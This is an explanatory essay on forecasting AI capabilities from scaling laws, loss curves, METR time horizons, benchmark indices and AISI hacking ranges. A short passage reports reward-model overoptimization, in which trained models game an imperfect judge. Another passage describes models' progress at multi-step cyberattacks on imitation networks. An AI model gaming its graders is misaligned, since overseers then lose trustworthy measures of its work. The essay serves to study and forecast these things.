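| 10 times as much | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.865 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

The first tenfold increase in spending lowers the loss by 0.072, or 3.7%, and the next by only 0.051. A fall of 0.072 raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token only from 14.4% to 15.5%. We can't tell from the formula whether the model has become slightly better at using commas or has learned to do long division.

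The formula also describes only models built in a similar way. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, in line with the 2020 paper's advice to use most extra compute for a larger model. The formula predicts a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla, which used about the same compute. Correcting the ratio of parameters to tokens therefore reduced the predicted loss by about four-fifths as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. A forecast of the best model for a given amount of compute would have been too pessimistic if it relied on the 2020 law.

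The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to data points recovered from the graphs in the DeepMind paper, and got a floor of 1.82 and quite different penalties. With these constants, the first tenfold increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.053 instead of 0.072.

Better training data changes the relationship too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They trained each model with at most 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny amount by current standards, so the split could differ for frontier models.

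Outsiders often don't know how much compute a developer used either. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10²⁶ operations each. People had generally assumed more, so a forecaster who put the popular estimates into a scaling law would have started with too high a compute figure.

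### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4

A developer that knows its own recipe and budget is in a much better position to predict its model's loss. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitting a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after the full run started, OpenAI used this fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was very close.

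OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's programming ability, as measured by HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems. A model passes a problem if its program gives the right results when run. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the average logarithm of the pass rate because it changes more smoothly than the pass rate. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers 23 problems in the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

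This result depended on small models solving each kind of problem at least occasionally. If a small model fails a problem in all of a thousand attempts, there is no measurable pass rate to extrapolate. Most of the abilities that worry people before a release are of this kind, because a new model would add little risk if earlier models already had them.

OpenAI could not predict GPT-4's result on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. The examples in the prompt are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost. The model is then given a case that breaks this pattern, such as a good bet that lost, and has to judge it by the odds rather than the outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, up to and including GPT-3.5. Extrapolating from them would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

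### Why predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already described this combination in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3. Accuracy was under 1% for versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion, while the loss fell smoothly across these sizes.

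Ganguli and colleagues worried about developers' incentives, because a predictable loss makes it easier to justify spending money on a larger model even though the developer doesn't know which abilities it will have. Users can also try a model on tasks that its developer never thought of testing. To illustrate this, the researchers had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, which the models weren't built to do, and found that the predictions were racially biased.

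Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected many more cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and some researchers had suspected that this type of model couldn't do the task at all. Then Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, beat chance.

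Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a correct answer 0.1% of the time (0.5 to the power of ten). As its accuracy per token improves steadily, its score on the test stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up:

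| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits the model got wrong, the apparent jump in ability with scale became a gradual improvement. They also found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full marks or nothing on multiple-choice questions. They even produced apparent emergence in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough score.

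I think their explanation is right for arithmetic... 

This explanation also fits other tasks with long, exact answers. Whether it makes the abilities predictable is a separate question. Jason Wei responded that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and a nearly correct answer is useless. Much misuse also requires getting everything right. A break-in that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so steady progress on each step can still bring a sudden rise in successful attacks. A forecaster who measures the individual steps may see the rise coming, if they know what the steps are.

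Some jumps in performance also remain when the scoring method changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes at the same loss. On several tasks, the models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under smooth scores. Loss predicted performance better than size did, but researchers could locate the threshold only by training a model past it.

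### How often task scores follow a law

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing results on 46 tasks and found that scores improved predictably with falling loss in only 39% of them. On the others, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the pattern completely.

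Other researchers have had more success. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted the scores of two mid-sized models on four multiple-choice tasks to within 2 percentage points, using about 1% of the models' training compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law linking compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy, without using loss, worked well on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters.

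These results are compatible because the successful forecasts kept the training recipe fixed and used tasks on which small models already show some progress, while Lourie and colleagues did not select tasks this way. A developer forecasting misuse is closer to the second situation, since it can't choose which dangerous abilities to forecast by how smoothly they improve. The 39% figure comes from small models on ordinary benchmarks, so it is not an estimate for dangerous abilities.

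### The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published

For years after GPT-4, the leading developers kept their models' losses secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed the losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should compare this measure and base shared safety standards on it, but admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

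The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have had no further training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main ones. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

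Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, compared with about one at the later rate.

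The sevenfold figure depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. There are also doubts about the data. OpenAI measured every model on a small, fixed set of code from its own codebase. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

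Another doubt concerns tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the series may not correct for this. For example, if a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, its total loss is 900. If the new tokenizer cuts the same file into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 1.00 per token. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't explain a steep fall two years later, in 2026.

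A change in the training data might lower a model's loss on some kinds of text more than on others. Patel and Han avoided comparing their models by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. If OpenAI put more code into the training mix in 2026, its models' loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code as something developers are still working out. Measuring loss on several kinds of text would help show whether a drop came from a change in the data.

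Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the faster improvement was a one-time catch-up. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to OpenAI's 0.68 to 0.70 range in about five or six months. At the old rate, this would take about three years.

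Anthropic's data give gw's explanation some support. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December in reply to OpenAI (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports a large drop for the November model. Techkoll adds that METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but a less obvious one, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That difference is what one would expect if OpenAI had been catching up, but it does not explain why there was some acceleration at Anthropic too.

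The two companies used different test texts, so the levels of the two curves aren't comparable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, says only the slopes can be compared.

As a forecast of what the models will do, Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 resembles OpenAI's 2019 list of misuses. The number is an improvement, but "transformative capabilities" could mean almost anything. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

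### What loss misses

Mowshowitz points out that the losses of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. During this period, OpenAI introduced its reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and are far better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors. Anyone who had watched only the losses would have wrongly concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

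The table uses figures that oaoage took from Kaplan's article. The scores are on Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the ECI, a capability index created by the research institute Epoch AI. GPT-4.5, a larger model without o3's reasoning training, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI puts o3 at 147 rather than the 149 used here, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison.

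The loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

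The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply but the ECI and METR's capability index showed no matching break. Techkoll describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers published on 5 December. Benchmark scores reflect both how good a model's base is and how well the model uses extra tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. If OpenAI got most of its gains from better use of tokens until 2025 and more of them from better base models afterwards, the loss could start falling steeply while the scores kept rising steadily. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note that it has reviewed less than its normal reports.

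### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Forecasters would like a formula for reinforcement learning as good as the one for pretraining. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The compute axis had no numbers, so outsiders could not use the chart to predict the accuracy that a given amount of compute would produce.

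The most thorough public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on it. They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

Here R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and M is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. A model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and a k of 1, reaches 40% at C_mid and 56% at ten times that compute. Another tenfold increase adds less than 4 percentage points.

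Khatri and colleagues used the early part of a training run of 100,000 processor-hours to predict how it would end, and the prediction held. They also found that training methods have different performance ceilings, and that the method ahead at the start may have the lower ceiling. This kind of forecast is useful to a developer with a run in progress, but it is much weaker than the GPT-4 forecast, which extrapolated ten-thousand-fold. Their formula also applies only to problems like those in the training set, here mostly mathematics, and doesn't estimate how far the skill carries over to other work.

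The grading can also fail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models to score well with an imperfect imitation of a judge. With more training, the scores the imitation gave kept rising, but the original judge's scores rose and then fell. A forecast based on the imitation's scores would have missed the decline.

Forecasters also have to guess when a developer will start using reinforcement learning on a large scale. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, against 6 points a year for other models. In a recent comment in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that at first only OpenAI's models sped up this way. Anthropic's models showed a similar speed-up only in late 2025, perhaps because the company scaled up the same kind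 of training later. Forecasters could not have predicted the date of either speed-up from the company's loss curve.

The gains are probably uneven across subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four capability measures, all weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It found none on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though that measure had few early data points. If the speed-up depends on checkable answers, hacking should benefit more than most kinds of misuse, because a program can test whether an exploit works. Grading propaganda or a plan for a laboratory experiment is slower and less reliable, so training loss may be a less misleading guide to capabilities in those areas.

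## Predictions from trends across released models

Forecasters can also plot the scores of released models against their release dates and extend the line. This needs no secret figures for compute or training data, and it picks up gains from reinforcement learning that a model's loss doesn't reflect. But the forecaster has to assume that whatever has been driving progress will continue at the same pace, often without knowing what it is.

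Forecasting from trends also requires benchmarks on which scores can still rise. Strong models soon get nearly everything on a benchmark right, which researchers call saturation, and the benchmark then can't distinguish a good model from a better one. METR delays this by rating tasks by how long people need to complete them. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

### How METR measures a time horizon

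Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. They measured it as follows:

1. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight.
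2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two.
3. They gave the tasks to 13 frontier models released since 2019 and fitted a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths.
4. They plotted each model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fitted a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

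In a research note from March, METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve in step 3, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- p is the model's chance of completing a task.
- t is the length of the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h.
- b sets how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% time horizons were about a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour then has an 80% chance of completing a 12-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a five-hour one.

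In "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

A time horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, though people often think it means how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon means roughly even odds across two-hour tasks as a group, but the odds on individual tasks vary widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

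The human times measure how long a task takes a capable newcomer. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about 30 to 90 minutes.

### What the trend predicted for November 2026

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. If the time horizon doubles every d months, the forecast for 20 months later is 2^(20/d) hours.

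| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of seven months. A forecaster who believed the signs of acceleration might have chosen four. The 3.6-month figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, so earlier forecasters could not have used it. The update also estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

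The forecast from the seven-month trend was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. Growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months. This can differ from the fitted line's 3.6 months because a line fitted to many models doesn't have to pass through the first and last ones.

The margin of error on the long-run trend would not have covered the result either. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave a range of 162 to 223 days for the doubling time since 2019 on its original tasks. Over 20 months, that range gives horizons of 7 to 14 hours. The margin of error reflects how well a straight line fits past models and does not account for the line getting steeper.

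However, the comparison with 27 hours is weak because METR changed the tasks. Two tasks that each take a person ten hours can differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, and a harder set gives the same model a shorter horizon. A reliable growth rate would also require the March 2025 models' horizons on the new tasks. For example, the doubling time would be 3.5 months if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on those tasks were only 30 minutes, and 4.0 months if it were still 50 minutes.

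METR's earlier change of tasks, in January 2026, raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over 20 months, doubling every 165 days gives 13-fold growth and doubling every 131 days gives 25-fold, so the choice of tasks alone nearly doubles the forecast.

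People who followed the trend closely have predicted both too much and too little progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that larger reinforcement-learning runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached little more than two hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the time horizon at the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, and by early March METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast and far below her March one, although she had METR's older, easier kind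 of task in mind.

Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach 167 hours in September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. If it returns to the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would do so in mid-2028, still before their earliest date.

### How precise the measurements are

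The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR already described its enlarged set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

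With so few hard tasks, the result depends heavily on the fitted curve. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been better. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the model's horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because of a few long machine-learning problems.

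The human times are noisy too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because they lack usable timed attempts. METR estimates that 80% of these values are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are the most likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

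By contrast, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out when it averages human times, even though the people who failed would often have needed longer.

ErnestScribbler also found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of 2.3 moves a forecast date by only about four months, so the growth rate matters more than the level of the horizons for predicting dates.

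An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, for instance, it has underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this range between 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in task length in those years may have required little improvement in the models.

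Other task sets give similar growth rates but different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to a set of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling time of 4.8 months. It estimates a horizon of 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, six times METR's.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR chose tasks that a program can score, and developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on the same kind of task, so models may improve faster on these tasks than on other work. To check for this, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a situation that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

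Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may be much bigger inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would imply. The exact ratios are not very reliable, because Naam estimated the benchmark-based horizons from capability scores instead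 of measuring them. But the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and a forecaster who reads "27 hours" as 27 hours of an employee's normal work will expect too much.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on human times. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they developed at Epoch AI with two researchers from Google DeepMind. They assume that each model has one capability number and each benchmark one difficulty number, and that scores follow this formula:

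score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D scores 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard.

The researchers find the values that best reproduce 1,324 known scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Only differences between the values matter, so the researchers set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. WinoGrande is a large set of pronoun puzzles like those OpenAI used to test GPT-2.

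GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, which makes the two models look similar. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 4% and GPT-5 50%. Combining easy and hard benchmarks thus lets Epoch AI measure progress over a much longer period than any one of them could cover. (The public index stretches the scale, which is why o3 scores 147 there and 2.51 here.)

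The best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and got 4.4 units, in what they call a naive forecast. Their formula for converting capability, C, into METR's time horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58). It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5, both fairly close to METR's measurements. At 0.55 units a year, horizons double about every four months.

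The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. These can't be 40-hour weeks, because the formula converts 4.4 units to about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or nearly a year of full-time work. The same trend line predicts about 39 hours for November 2026, compared with the 27 that METR measured on its harder tasks. So far, this forecast has been much more accurate than the seven-month trend, but it had the advantage of starting in late 2025, after the speed-up had begun.

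A model's overall score doesn't show which tasks it is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. An overall score could therefore mislead a developer worried about hacking. Estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are also uncertain, and probably too high, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet.

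### Telling when the pace has changed

Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, five months later, so either something else started the acceleration or the estimated date is a few months early. A date like this comes from fitting two straight lines to the scores of a modest number of models and choosing the meeting point that gives the best fit.

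*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The evidence for the faster rate was at first only six data points. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' compute and they could no longer scale it up so quickly. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which equals tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not come by then.

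Very recent changes are the hardest to judge. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes how Anthropic looked for a break in its own version of the index when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the break was placed at Opus 4.5, but by a factor of 4.28 if it was placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. The slope after the later break depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos Preview, so one unusually good model could produce the higher figure.

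AI now helps to develop AI, which could cause a lasting change in these trends. Newsroom America reports that METR studied this at Anthropic and found that AI might be doubling the speed of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outside forecasters therefore have to wait for the effect to show up in released models.

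### A backtest and its forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting methods on past scores from six benchmarks. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups and used each method to predict the scores of every group after the first, fitting it each time to all the earlier groups.

Two of the methods predicted a benchmark score directly, from training compute or from release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1, and then converted it into a score. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. PC-1 is a statistical summary of a model's results on several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

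| Starting from | Directly | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute when combined with either general measure, perhaps because release date also reflects improvements in training methods. The differences between methods are not very reliable, since each test period had few frontier models. For their final forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date to predict Elo ratings and then forecast from those ratings, because nearly every frontier model had a public Elo rating.

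The researchers made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, meaning the effort people put into getting a model's best performance. More elicitation can improve results more than a new model does. With the researchers' simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The best public system built around the same model fixed 62%.

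The forecast for January 2026 was 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and the benchmark's maintainers got about 74% from the same model with a very simple agent. The high forecast was therefore about 6 points too high, and the low forecast about 20 points too low. The gap between low and high elicitation was about 7 points instead of the predicted 33, because newer models needed much less help.

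On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had solved nearly every exercise when given 30 attempts at each. The forecasts were probably too low, but the repeated attempts make it unclear by how much. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too low because their method left out the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

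### Trends in hacking ability

Hacking is the kind of misuse with the best trend data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, grades hacking tasks on four levels from novice to expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

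AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are imitation computer networks for practising attacks, to test whether a model can carry an attack from one stage to the next. One range imitates a company's network, and the full attack takes 32 steps. *Detecting and Fixing Emotional Distress in LLMs*, a digest of AI research, reports that with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Opus 4.6's best run completed 22 steps, which would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack.

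These two averages can support very different forecasts. The average reaches 32 in early 2030 if models keep adding the same number of steps each month, but in early 2027 if the number of steps keeps doubling every seven months. AISI saw the first complete run in April 2026, when Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A complete run is easier to achieve than an average of 32, and AISI allowed ten times as many tokens. Even so, Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6 under the same conditions. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the gains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that spring as among the largest it had seen on its ranges.

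Raising the token budget is a form of elicitation, and it improved results on this range. An attacker can buy more tokens without waiting for a better model, so a forecast based on a small budget will overestimate how long a well-funded attacker will take to reach a given capability.

AISI has since built harder ranges, with stronger security measures. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy. Kovacs (2026) identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that AISI had not planted a flaw for them to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The centre wants organisations to install security fixes within hours.

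When models solve a range in the first round of testing, a forecaster learns only the minimum they can do. AISI needs a harder range to find out how much more these two models can do and how fast the ability is growing.

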